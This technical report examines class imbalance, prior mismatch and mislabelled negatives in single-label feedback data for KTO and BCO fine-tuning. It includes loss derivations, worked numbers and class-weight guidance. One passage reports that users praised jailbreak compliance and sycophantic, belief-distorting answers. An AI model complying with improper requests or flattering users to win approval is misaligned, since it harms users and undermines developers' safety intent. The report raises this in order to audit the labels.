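# Class imbalance and prior mismatch in desirable and undesirable feedback data

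## How models are trained on responses marked good or bad

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further for a particular purpose, usually with far less data than the original training used. Some of that data consists of single responses marked good or bad, for example because a user pressed thumbs-down or a program the model wrote passed its tests. Such data is rarely balanced. It may contain ten bad responses for every good one, or equal numbers of each even though nearly everything the model produces in live use is good. Some of the responses marked bad may also be acceptable. People tend to call all of this "class imbalance", but the term covers several faults that differ in how they affect what the fine-tuned model learns to avoid. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

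### One label per response

Each record has a prompt, one response and one label. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a manual page for its TRL training library, gives a minimal example with the prompt "The sky is", the response "blue." and the label True. Records labeled good are called desirable examples, and those labeled bad are called undesirable examples. The class ratio of the training set is the number of desirable examples divided by the number of undesirable ones. The class prior is the share of responses that are good in a stated population, such as the training set or live traffic.

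The older and better-studied format is the comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This shows only relative quality, since both responses could be excellent or both poor. Labels on single responses are easier to collect, because users of a chat service will press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button but will rarely read two answers and rank them.

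Much data with single labels begins as comparisons. The TRL software automatically splits each comparison, labelling the preferred response True and the other False. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) builds its training examples the same way. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) also did this in *KTO*, and called it "a naive assumption, made for the sake of simplicity".

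They also tested whether their method depended on paired responses. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's responses beat human-approved ones 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on the full comparisons. The margins of error are more than three percentage points either side, so it is safer to conclude only that the model trained on less data was no worse. However, its labels still came from comparisons, and labels from users pressing buttons may be quite different.

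### Implied reward

The methods below all measure change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model under training gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The implied reward is the log of their ratio:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

At the start of training the two models are identical, so r is zero for every response. An r of 2.3 means that fine-tuning has made the response ten times more likely, and an r of −2.3 means that the response has become ten times less likely. These rewards are calculated from how training has changed each response's probability so far, not supplied by anyone, and the losses use them as the model's current score for each response.

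A constant β, commonly 0.1, scales the implied reward. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. Some papers include β in the reward, but in this report r is always the unscaled log ratio.

For comparisons, the standard loss comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. With y_w as the winner, y_l as the loser, and σ as the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, it is one line:

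DPO loss = −log σ( βr(x, y_w) − βr(x, y_l) )

For a pair of responses, the loss depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the rejected response serves as the reference point for the preferred one. A response labelled on its own has no such partner, so a loss for single labels needs a different reference point.

### Two losses for single labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues took their answer from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization or KTO, has this loss for one example:

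desirable: λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

undesirable: λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ]

Training averages the loss over all the examples. The reference point z₀ is the implied reward r that counts as neither good nor bad. The loss shrinks as r rises above z₀ for a desirable example, and as r drops below z₀ for an undesirable one. The class weights λ_D and λ_U multiply the loss for desirable and undesirable examples. Both are 1 by default, and practitioners change them when the counts are unequal.

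In principle, z₀ is the average implied reward of the tuned model's own responses, which is the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference model. If training raises the reward of a good response through a change that also raises the reward of everything else the model is likely to write, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve. To improve the loss, the change has to be specific to the good response.

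Computing z₀ properly would mean sampling fresh responses throughout training, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from each small batch. It pairs each prompt with the next example's response, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1. It then averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. Every example in the batch shares the resulting value. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched pairs because people have often chosen those responses for being notably good or bad, which makes their rewards unrepresentative. They also treat z₀ as a constant when computing the update, so no gradient passes through it.

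The estimate of z₀ is biased, as its inventors say, and batches of two or three examples also make it noisy; Hugging Face recommends at least four per step. Some users leave z₀ out altogether. *LaneRoPE* (2026), which trains models to reason in several coordinated streams, does so because estimating it takes extra computation and because the model starts out close to the one that generated the data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues left z₀ out for a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed.

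The other loss treats the problem as ordinary classification. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the implied reward as the score of a classifier that should say "good" for desirable examples and "bad" for undesirable ones. Binary Classifier Optimization, or BCO, applies the binary cross-entropy loss, the usual one for yes-or-no classifiers:

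desirable: −log σ( βr − δ )

undesirable: −log σ( −(βr − δ) )

The reference point δ is the midpoint between the average βr of the desirable examples and the average βr of the undesirable ones, smoothed over recent batches. Jung and colleagues write the full loss as the average loss over the desirable examples plus the average loss over the undesirable ones, whereas KTO averages over all examples together.

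The BCO paper objects to KTO's replacing negative values of its reference point with zero. As the tuned model moves away from the reference model, the average implied reward of responses drawn from the reference model must fall below zero. The paper argues that a reference point that cannot also fall below zero keeps the tuned model too close to the reference model. In the paper's experiments, BCO roughly matched DPO on two comparison datasets, while KTO generally fell short of DPO. However, the experiments used the same settings for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times DPO's, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to KTO.

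### One good and one bad example, with numbers

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the training set holds two responses to it: a sentence naming Canberra, marked good, and a sentence naming Sydney, marked bad. Training is under way, β is 0.1, both class weights are 1, and z₀ for this batch is 1. (The numbers are invented.)

The reference model gives the Canberra sentence a log-probability of −20 and the tuned model gives it −14, so r = 6 and the sentence has become about 400 times more likely. Then β(r − z₀) = 0.5, σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.38. The slope of that loss with respect to the response's log-probability has size β × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.0235, which determines how strongly the update raises the log-probability of a desirable example.

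The Sydney sentence has a log-probability of −18 under the reference model and −25 under the tuned one, so r = −7. Then β(z₀ − r) = 0.8, σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.31. The size of the slope is 0.1 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.0214. Because the sentence is labeled bad, the update lowers its log-probability.

The push equals β × σ × (1 − σ), times the class weight. It peaks at 0.025 when r equals the reference point and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. If the Sydney sentence had already dropped to r = −49, fifty units below z₀, the push would be about 0.0007, a thirty-eighth of the peak. That seems sensible, since the model has already learned to disfavour the sentence. But the push shrinks just as much for an undesirable response fifty units *above* the reference point, which the model has come to favour strongly despite its label. BCO behaves differently in that case, and the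 table gives the size of the push for both losses at β = 0.1, with distances in units of r.

| Implied reward relative to the reference point | KTO, either label | BCO, desirable (upward) | BCO, undesirable (downward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0007 | 0.0993 | 0.0007 |
| −20 | 0.0105 | 0.0881 | 0.0119 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| +20 | 0.0105 | 0.0119 | 0.0881 |
| +50 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0993 |

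BCO updates the model most on the examples the model currently gets most wrong, while KTO barely updates it on them. Which is better depends on whether those examples are labeled correctly. If a label is wrong, KTO's small update protects the model from learning the mistake, and Ethayarajh and colleagues present it partly as a protection. If the label is right and the example is just hard, a model trained with KTO may never learn it, as they acknowledge.

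The experiments do not settle which curve works better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with the logarithmic one that BCO also uses, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. With other models and a different reference point, Jung and colleagues got better results from the logarithmic curve than from KTO.

This protection against wrong labels is also limited. At the first step, every implied reward is zero and so is z₀, so KTO trains on every example at full strength, whether its label is right or wrong. A mislabelled response loses its influence only if the rest of the data has already moved the model far in the direction opposite to its label.

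### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one response, the combined probability of the others rises by the same amount. An undesirable example identifies a response that should become less likely but, unlike a desirable example, doesn't identify one that should become more likely. Neither loss function has a term that specifies which other responses should gain the probability.

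When training lowers one candidate's probability, where that probability goes depends on the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for each candidate into probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the update raises every other candidate's raw score in proportion to the probability that candidate already has.

A badly informed model might predict the next word after "The capital of Australia is" with probabilities of 45% for Melbourne, 40% for Sydney, 10% for Canberra and 5% for Perth. One large training step against Sydney, applied directly to the raw scores, lowers Sydney to 20% and raises Melbourne to 65%, while Canberra stays at 10% and Perth falls slightly below 5%. The label on Sydney was correct and the update reduced the loss, but the model is now more likely to say Melbourne and hardly more likely to say Canberra, the correct answer.

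*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect as "rich-get-richer" and argues that repeated negative feedback takes probability away from less likely but valid lines of reasoning. Whether this does harm depends on which response gains probability. If Canberra had been the most likely alternative, the same push against Sydney would have helped it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues more narrowly that negative updates are a normal part of preference learning and become destructive when they keep lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely.

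KTO's fading push only partly protects against that. The strength of the push depends on how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, so a response to which the reference model already gave almost no probability still starts at r = 0 and receives the full push. Real models also share parameters across prompts, so pushing against one answer can have side effects on answers to other questions.

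### Four faults that the word "imbalance" can hide

Unequal counts are the simplest case. Suppose a small model writes database queries, and an automatic test passes 200 of them and fails 2,000. Every label is correct, and the class ratio of 0.1 reflects the model's actual performance. With equal class weights, KTO's first pass over this data still pushes the probability of ten responses down for every one it pushes up, all with about the same strength. Most of the training signal is therefore about what to avoid, and the model's existing tendencies largely determine what it writes instead. The counts also affect z₀, which KTO estimates from the responses in the batch. Most of those here are failed queries, and training may lower their probability even when they follow unrelated prompts.

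Prior mismatch occurs when the proportion of good responses in the training data differs from the proportion in use. It is a separate problem from class imbalance and can occur even in a perfectly balanced set. For example, 95% of a travel assistant's live answers might be good, while reviewers select 500 good and 500 bad ones for training. If a type of borderline answer makes up the same share of good answers as of bad ones, it has a 50% chance of being good in the training set but a 95% chance in live traffic. A classifier trained on the balanced set will therefore underestimate the chance that such answers are good. This matters for BCO because it trains the language model itself as a classifier.

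The third possibility is prompt mismatch, where the desirable and undesirable examples come from different mixes of prompts. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* describes an assistant that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up data comes mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down data mostly from coding requests. Even if the counts are equal and each label is fair, the model trains on many bad answers to coding questions and few good ones, which gives it little information about what a good answer looks like. It may learn to avoid the general features of code along with the actual mistakes.

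Finally, some acceptable responses may be recorded as bad. For example, someone asks for a lentil soup recipe, gets two good ones, and picks the one with cumin. Splitting that comparison into single labels makes the other recipe an undesirable example. The contamination rate is the share of responses recorded as undesirable that are actually acceptable. The loss trains the model away from these responses, and more data of the same kind repeats the error.

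The class ratio alone cannot distinguish these cases. Splitting each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example balances the classes, and because every prompt appears once in each class, it also rules out prompt mismatch. But it fixes the class prior at one half regardless of how good the model's responses are, and it labels every decent response that lost its comparison as undesirable.

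## Finding out what the labels mean and where the class ratio comes from

Many feedback datasets mix several kinds of label. One file might combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live chat service with comparisons from a public dataset, so its overall class ratio describes neither source. An audit therefore starts by separating the examples by source, before choosing a loss or setting class weights.

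| Source of the labels | What an undesirable label records | What sets the class ratio | What to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | A user disliked the response enough to click | Quality, and who bothers to click | Independent judgements of a random sample of all responses |
| One positive reaction, with silence counted as bad | Nobody reacted | Mostly how rarely people react | Independent judgements of the silent responses |
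| Scores with a cut-off | The score fell below the cut-off | Where the cut-off lies | The original scores |
| Comparisons split in two | Another response won | The splitting itself, which always gives 1 | A judgement of each response on its own |

### Identical thumbs from two different services

Suppose a service writes 1,000,000 responses, 80% of them good. Users press thumbs-up on 0.5% of the good responses and thumbs-down on 3% of the bad ones. These percentages are labelling rates, the probability that a response of a given quality receives a label. The service therefore collects 4,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down.

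Another service also writes 1,000,000 responses, but only 40% of them are good, and its users react to 1% of the good responses and 1% of the bad ones. It too collects 4,000 thumbs up and 6,000 thumbs down. Nobody could distinguish the two services using this feedback alone, although the second writes bad responses three times as often as the first.

Write p for the share of good responses in live traffic, a for the labelling rate of good responses and b for the labelling rate of bad ones. Then:

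class ratio = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ a / b ]

This is 4 × 1/6 for the 80% service and 2/3 × 1 for the 40% service, or 0.67 for both. Because there are three unknowns and only two counts, almost any p fits the counts. If users had reacted to every good response, p would be 0.4%, and if they had reacted to every bad one, it would be 99.4%. Collecting ten times as many thumbs would not narrow that range. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that users never press thumbs-up on a bad response or thumbs-down on a good one.

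The 6,000 undesirable examples are correct in both cases, but it would be a mistake to read 60% as the failure rate. Someone at the 80% service who made that mistake might collect even more undesirable examples and train a mostly good model mainly on what to avoid. Labelling rates can also differ among bad responses. If users flag insults but not slightly wrong dates, the undesirable examples will teach the model to avoid insults but will include few wrong dates.

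### How often people click

Explicit reactions are rare in the services that have published figures. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked a thumb icon on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found explicit reactions to fewer than 2% of the scientific literature reports written by the Asta research tools.

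The share of feedback that is positive varies widely. Students using an essay-feedback tool in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) reacted to about 3% of the grammar comments they viewed, and 92% of their reactions were likes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counted 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes on 27,587 comments from a public service that reviews research papers, so 59% of the votes were positive. Students who found a grammar comment useless may not have reacted at all, so the higher share of likes doesn't show that the grammar comments were better.

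The class ratio can shift even within one service. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 563,612 thumbs ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Overall, 79.8% were thumbs up, but the monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, which took the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down from 2.7 to 5.1. Better models could explain the rise, but so could a change in who gives ratings or what they ask about. The share of rated conversations about software development did fall.

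People rate far more often when asked. In a trial of a genomics assistant, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) recorded 96 ratings for 111 conversations. The researchers had asked participants for feedback as part of the trial, so a public service should expect a lower rate. But if a service asks for a rating in a small random share of sessions and gets one in most of them, self-selection is much less of a concern.

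### What a random sample adds

Having people judge a random sample of all the model's responses, without seeing the thumbs, directly distinguishes the service where 80% of responses are good from the one where 40% are. A sample of 400 gives the share of good responses to within four or five percentage points. Dividing the number of thumbs-up by the estimated number of good responses, and the number of thumbs-down by the estimated number of bad ones, then gives the two labelling rates. The sample has to include responses that drew no reaction, because a sample of only labelled responses would be 40% good at both services.

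This is worth doing separately for each main type of request, because users asking for code may click at different rates from users asking for poems, and a single overall labelling rate would hide this.

Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but can badly distort the estimate. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on a set of responses, half of which users had received well and half badly. Every model was biased towards "good". The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly labelled 89.1% of the well-received responses but only 61.5% of the badly received ones. With those error rates, it would label 79% of responses good at the 80% service and 59% at the 40% service, which halves the gap. DeepSeek V3 correctly labelled 99.7% of the well-received responses but only 11.6% of the badly received ones, so it would label 97% of responses good at the first service and 93% at the second.

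The bias is correctable if the error rates are known. Let t be the share of good responses that the judge calls good, and f the share of bad responses that it also calls good. Then:

p = (share the judge calls good − f) / (t − f)

For Claude Opus 4.7 at the 40% service, this is (0.587 − 0.385) / (0.891 − 0.385), which recovers 0.40. The rates should come from a few hundred of the service's own responses that people have judged. Hong and colleagues treated user reactions as ground truth, and many of their failures were problems such as verbosity, so their rates may not carry over to a task where "bad" means factually wrong. When t and f are close, as for DeepSeek V3, small errors in either one cause large errors in the estimate.

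Human judges' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They kept only the 1.26 million votes on models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It also rose within individual voters, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024.

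A thumbs-down from one year may therefore mark a response that would have drawn no complaint a year earlier. Training on both periods together teaches the model to avoid some responses and produce others of equal quality, depending on when they were judged, so each label needs a date. Chen and colleagues measured this drift by estimating each month's harshness from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting it reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team running its own audit could do something similar by mixing the same few dozen old responses into every round of judging.

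### What users praise and complain about

We can know what share of responses users like without knowing whether they like the right things. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines this in the most detail, studying what people type next instead of which button they press. It uses two public collections of conversations. Those in WildChat come from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and those in LMSYS come from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors go to test models.

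Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, whereas earlier annotators had labelled only selected messages. They labelled each message as praising the previous response, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, asking for missing information, or containing no feedback. Two of them independently labelled about half the conversations and agreed well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

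Praise was rare, while negative feedback was common and made up much of the later conversation. Nam and colleagues found the same pattern at Google, where an automatic classifier marked about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. The class ratio is therefore well below 1 for follow-up messages, but often well above 1 for thumbs. This is probably because, as Nam and colleagues suggest, users have to type a complaint to get a better answer but gain nothing by typing thanks.

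Many such complaints are mild. Someone who receives a working chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis has given negative feedback under this scheme, though the chart may have been a good first attempt. Behaviour without words is even harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones in the same 40,000 sessions that produced 65 dislikes, and some of those users may only have wanted a second version. Users of the paper-review service marked as resolved 24% of the comments they had upvoted and 41% of those they had downvoted, which suggests that they used this option both to record a fix and to dismiss a comment.

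Extracting the feedback automatically adds more errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in their fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A stronger model might do better, but anyone using one should check it against hand-labelled conversations, as Liu and colleagues did.

The positive labels have a more worrying fault, because they can reward the model for complying with improper requests. Liu and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to compare 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise with 1,000 random requests from each collection. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts at jailbreaking (talking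 a model out of its safety rules), and the praise encouraged the model to go further. The evidence from WildChat was mixed, since the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average.

Button clicks have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The problem also affects comparisons. *EvalTree* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer toxic answers to non-toxic ones, which were often refusals.

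If developers train on these labels without checking them, flattery and compliance with harmful requests become desirable examples, and some correct refusals become undesirable ones. The model then learns to avoid behaviour the developers wanted. An audit should therefore include the examples labelled desirable. A practical start is to run a safety classifier over the prompts of those examples and have people judge the answers to the prompts it flags.

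Liu and colleagues also used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on examples labeled by automatically detected praise and complaints. Training Vicuna-7B on the LMSYS data left its score on the short questions of MT-Bench unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3. Training Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, on the WildChat data raised its MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 5.08. The experiment cannot separate the effect of misplaced praise from that of detection errors, but it gives little reason to train on such labels without checking them first.

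### When silence counts as a bad mark

Some services offer only a positive reaction, such as the Love reaction that Meta has used as a training signal. Recording every other response as undesirable can mislabel many good ones. If the 80% service discarded its thumbs-down data and kept its 4,000 thumbs up, it would have 996,000 undesirable examples, of which 796,000 are good. The contamination rate is 80% there and 40% at the 40% service, almost exactly the share of good responses in each service's live traffic.

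When only a tiny fraction of good responses get a reaction, the responses without one are close to a random sample of everything the model wrote. If the model is better, more of these responses are good, so they are less suitable as negatives. Training on them as undesirable makes the model's ordinary behaviour less likely.

A more common signal does not necessarily make its absence more informative. The Asta researchers used clicks on links in a report as their success signal because clicks were much more common than thumbs. Reports that a language model judged to be high quality had an average click rate of 5.5%, against 3.8% for low-quality ones. If those rates are the chance that a report gets a click, and a report is equally likely to be high or low quality beforehand, a click raises the probability that it is high quality to 59%, while no click lowers it to 49.6%. A click is weak evidence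 of quality and the lack of one is almost no evidence, so a report without clicks is best treated as unlabeled.

### Scores with a cut-off

Ratings from one to five carry more information than thumbs, but converting them to two classes discards most of it. Suppose raters give 5% of responses a 1, 10% a 2, 25% a 3, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. Counting 4 and 5 as desirable gives a class ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Counting 3 as desirable too moves a quarter of the responses into the desirable class, and the ratio becomes 85 to 15, or 5.7.

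The cut-off also affects what the model learns to avoid. With the higher cut-off, most undesirable examples are passable answers with a score of 3, and only one in eight is a complete failure with a score of 1. The loss does not distinguish between them, so the model mainly learns to avoid mediocre answers. The lower cut-off gives fewer undesirable examples, but most of them are real failures. Setting the cut-off at the median score to balance the classes is the least informative choice, because the class ratio is then near 1 for any model.

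Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores when using KTO on such data. Leaving out the middle score is a cruder version of the same idea. Both methods require the original scores, so they should stay in the file after conversion.

### How many losers are good

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many wrong labels come from splitting comparisons. Suppose each response is acceptable with probability q, independently of the other, and an acceptable response always beats an unacceptable one.

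With probability q², both responses are acceptable, and splitting the comparison labels an acceptable response undesirable. With probability (1 − q)², both are unacceptable, and splitting labels an unacceptable response desirable. In the remaining cases, exactly one response is acceptable and it wins, so both labels are correct.

| q | Losers that are acceptable | Winners that are unacceptable | Wrong labels overall |
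|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 41% |

Even in the best case, when q = 0.5, a quarter of the labels are wrong. The value of q determines which class has more of the errors. For a weak model or a hard task, the losers are reliable negatives, but the winners need checking. For a strong model, the winners are reliable, but most of the losers are acceptable responses that the model shouldn't be trained to avoid.

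Once q passes about 0.71, q² exceeds one half, and an undesirable label on a loser is wrong more often than right. The two error rates therefore suggest treating losers as unlabeled from about q = 0.7 upwards, which makes it possible to use methods that correct for contamination. At q = 0.9, most comparisons are between two good answers, so the desirable and undesirable examples differ mainly in whatever decides between good answers, such as length or tone. A model trained on these labels learns to avoid the losing style and gets little information about real failures.

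Real judgements fit the independence assumption surprisingly well in at least one case. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Over 321 such rating events, they accepted 625 of the 963 responses, so q was 0.65. They accepted all three responses in 85 events, two in 140, one in 90 and none in 6.

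If two of the three responses from each event were drawn at random and compared, the counts imply that both would be acceptable in 41% of comparisons and both unacceptable in 11%. The model predicts 42% and 12%. However, the prompts concerned social and cultural questions with several reasonable answers, and the researchers had tried to make the three responses take different positions. No one chose a winner either, so the assumption that acceptable responses always win was not tested.

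### What the simple model leaves out

Prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts have q = 1 and the other half have q = 0.4, the average is still 0.7, but 58% of losers are acceptable instead of 49%, and 18% of winners are unacceptable instead of 9%. The variance of q across prompts adds to both error rates, so the table understates both for any dataset that mixes easy and hard requests. Rater mistakes also increase both rates. If raters prefer the unacceptable response in one in ten comparisons with an acceptable one, the share of losers that are acceptable rises from 49% to 53% at q = 0.7.

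Dropping ties, however, removes many of the comparisons that would produce wrong labels, because raters are most likely to declare a tie when two responses are of similar quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21% among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena. If raters declared a tie in half the cases where both responses were acceptable or both unacceptable, dropping those ties would reduce the share of losers that are acceptable from 49% to about 35% at q = 0.7.

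Letting annotators reject both responses can remove unacceptable winners, but it leaves acceptable losers in the data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark "Neither response is valid" and removed a comparison if even one annotator did so. If this caught every pair of unacceptable responses, all the remaining winners would be acceptable. But the acceptable share of losers would rise to q / (2 − q), which is 54% at q = 0.7, because every loser in the discarded comparisons was unacceptable.

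"Both are bad" votes also give a rough estimate of q where nobody has judged responses individually. In the model, their share of all votes is (1 − q)². The 17.1% average from Chen and colleagues implies that q was about 0.59 and that about 34% of losers were acceptable. In fourteen pairs of unchanged models that they could follow through both years, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, which lowers the implied share of acceptable losers from 37% to 27%. Any contamination rate therefore depends on whose standard is applied and when.

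The share of acceptable responses among the negatives also depends on how the dataset's makers chose the rejected response. Some generate several candidates and take the rejected response from the lower end. With four independent candidates, the worst is acceptable only if all four are, which at q = 0.9 happens 66% of the time, compared with 81% for two candidates. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better-written instructions raise the quality of these rejected responses and make the comparisons more informative, since the model has to learn a finer distinction. This helps DPO, which uses only the difference between the two responses, but it puts more good responses among the negatives if the comparisons are split into desirable and undesirable examples.

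*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) shows how similar preferred and rejected responses can be. In its data, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72% of each group were refusals. At least 44% of the comparisons must therefore have been between two refusals. Splitting such a pair into separate labels marks one refusal as desirable and the other as undesirable, which gives the model no consistent signal about whether to refuse.

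### What dropping half of each comparison tests

Ethayarajh and colleagues called their own splitting naive. They expected that a more careful conversion would probably work better, but left it to future work. Their experiment with one response per prompt doesn't address this problem. In that experiment, which used the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO's win rate against the human-approved answers was 65.2% with all the responses and 63.1% with one per prompt, a difference well within the margin of error.

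They repeated the test with another 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons. Keeping one response from each comparison lowered KTO's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 53.5% to 50.0%, still well above the 40.0% that DPO reached with both responses. These results show that KTO does not need both responses from a comparison. But each remaining label depends on whether the response won or lost against one that is no longer in the file. Dropping responses at random leaves the share of losers that are acceptable at q².

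To measure that share directly, someone has to judge losers without seeing the winners they were paired with. Two hundred randomly chosen losers are enough to estimate the contamination rate to within seven percentage points. Judging the same number of winners shows whether the desirable examples also need cleaning.

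## Setting the class weights

When the labels are mostly right and only the counts are unequal, the usual remedy is to scale up the loss on the rarer class. The small model that writes database queries had 200 desirable examples and 2,000 undesirable ones, so setting the desirable weight λ_D to 10 gives the two classes equal influence on the model at the start of training.

### The recommended range

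Write n_D and n_U for the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping one weight at 1 and changing the other so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 4/3

The fraction in the middle is the effective ratio, the class ratio after weighting. For the database queries, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D should be between 10 and 13.33. The KTO paper gives the upper limit for a 1:10 class ratio as 10.33, apparently a slip, since ten times 4/3 is 13.33 and the paper's experiment uses 13.33. When desirable examples are more common, λ_D stays at 1 and λ_U rises instead. Claude's users gave 5.1 thumbs up for every thumbs down in July 2025, so λ_U would be between about 3.8 and 5.1.

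Hugging Face gives the same range, 1:1 to 4:3, in both the current manual for its TRL library and the manual for version 0.15. The library does not apply the rule automatically, so the user has to set the weights.

The two ends of the range are the ratios that worked best in two sets of experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed examples from one class or the other in three comparison datasets (Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's HH and OpenAssistant) and found that an effective ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever class was smaller. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. The range is therefore a sensible place to start a search, but it may not contain the best ratio for a new dataset.

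KTO's loss function is based on prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The recommended weights instead place slightly more emphasis on desirable examples.

### Responses with both good and bad labels

The weights matter most when the same response, or a group of responses that the model treats alike, has labels of both kinds. A stock refusal, for example, might get thumbs up from some users and thumbs down from others. Let s be the share of its labels that are desirable, and let u = β(r − z₀), the scaled distance between its implied reward and the reference point. If the reference point stays fixed, the average KTO loss for this response is

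s λ_D [1 − σ(u)] + (1 − s) λ_U σ(u)

which rearranges to

s λ_D + [ (1 − s) λ_U − s λ_D ] σ(u)

Only σ(u) changes during training, and the bracket in front of it is a constant. If the bracket is negative, the loss keeps falling as u rises, so training pushes the response up without limit. If it is positive, training pushes the response down without limit. The bracket changes sign at

s = λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

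KTO therefore works like a weighted vote in which the side with more total weight determines the entire outcome. With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of the equal-weight case, in which the ideal KTO model always produces the response that the majority prefers.

Cross-entropy, the loss in BCO, behaves differently. Its average for the same response is

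−s λ_D log σ(u) − (1 − s) λ_U log σ(−u)

where u now stands for βr − δ. Setting the slope to zero gives a finite optimum:

u = log [ s / (1 − s) ] + log ( λ_D / λ_U )

The second term is the same for every response, so changing the weights shifts all the optimal scores by one constant without changing their order. If training covered every possible response to a prompt, the shift would cancel out, because the model's probabilities must add up to one. Under KTO, by contrast, changing the weights can reverse the direction in which training pushes a response.

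Suppose a dataset starts out balanced and someone discards 90% of its desirable examples at random, then sets λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1. The threshold is 1/14.33, or 7%. This is less lenient than it looks, because the discarding has lowered every response's share of desirable labels. A response that had 43 desirable labels and 57 undesirable ones now has about 4.3 desirable and 57 undesirable, a 7% share, so the threshold is 43% on the original data. The table shows the same change for several responses, and its cross-entropy columns give the optimal u.

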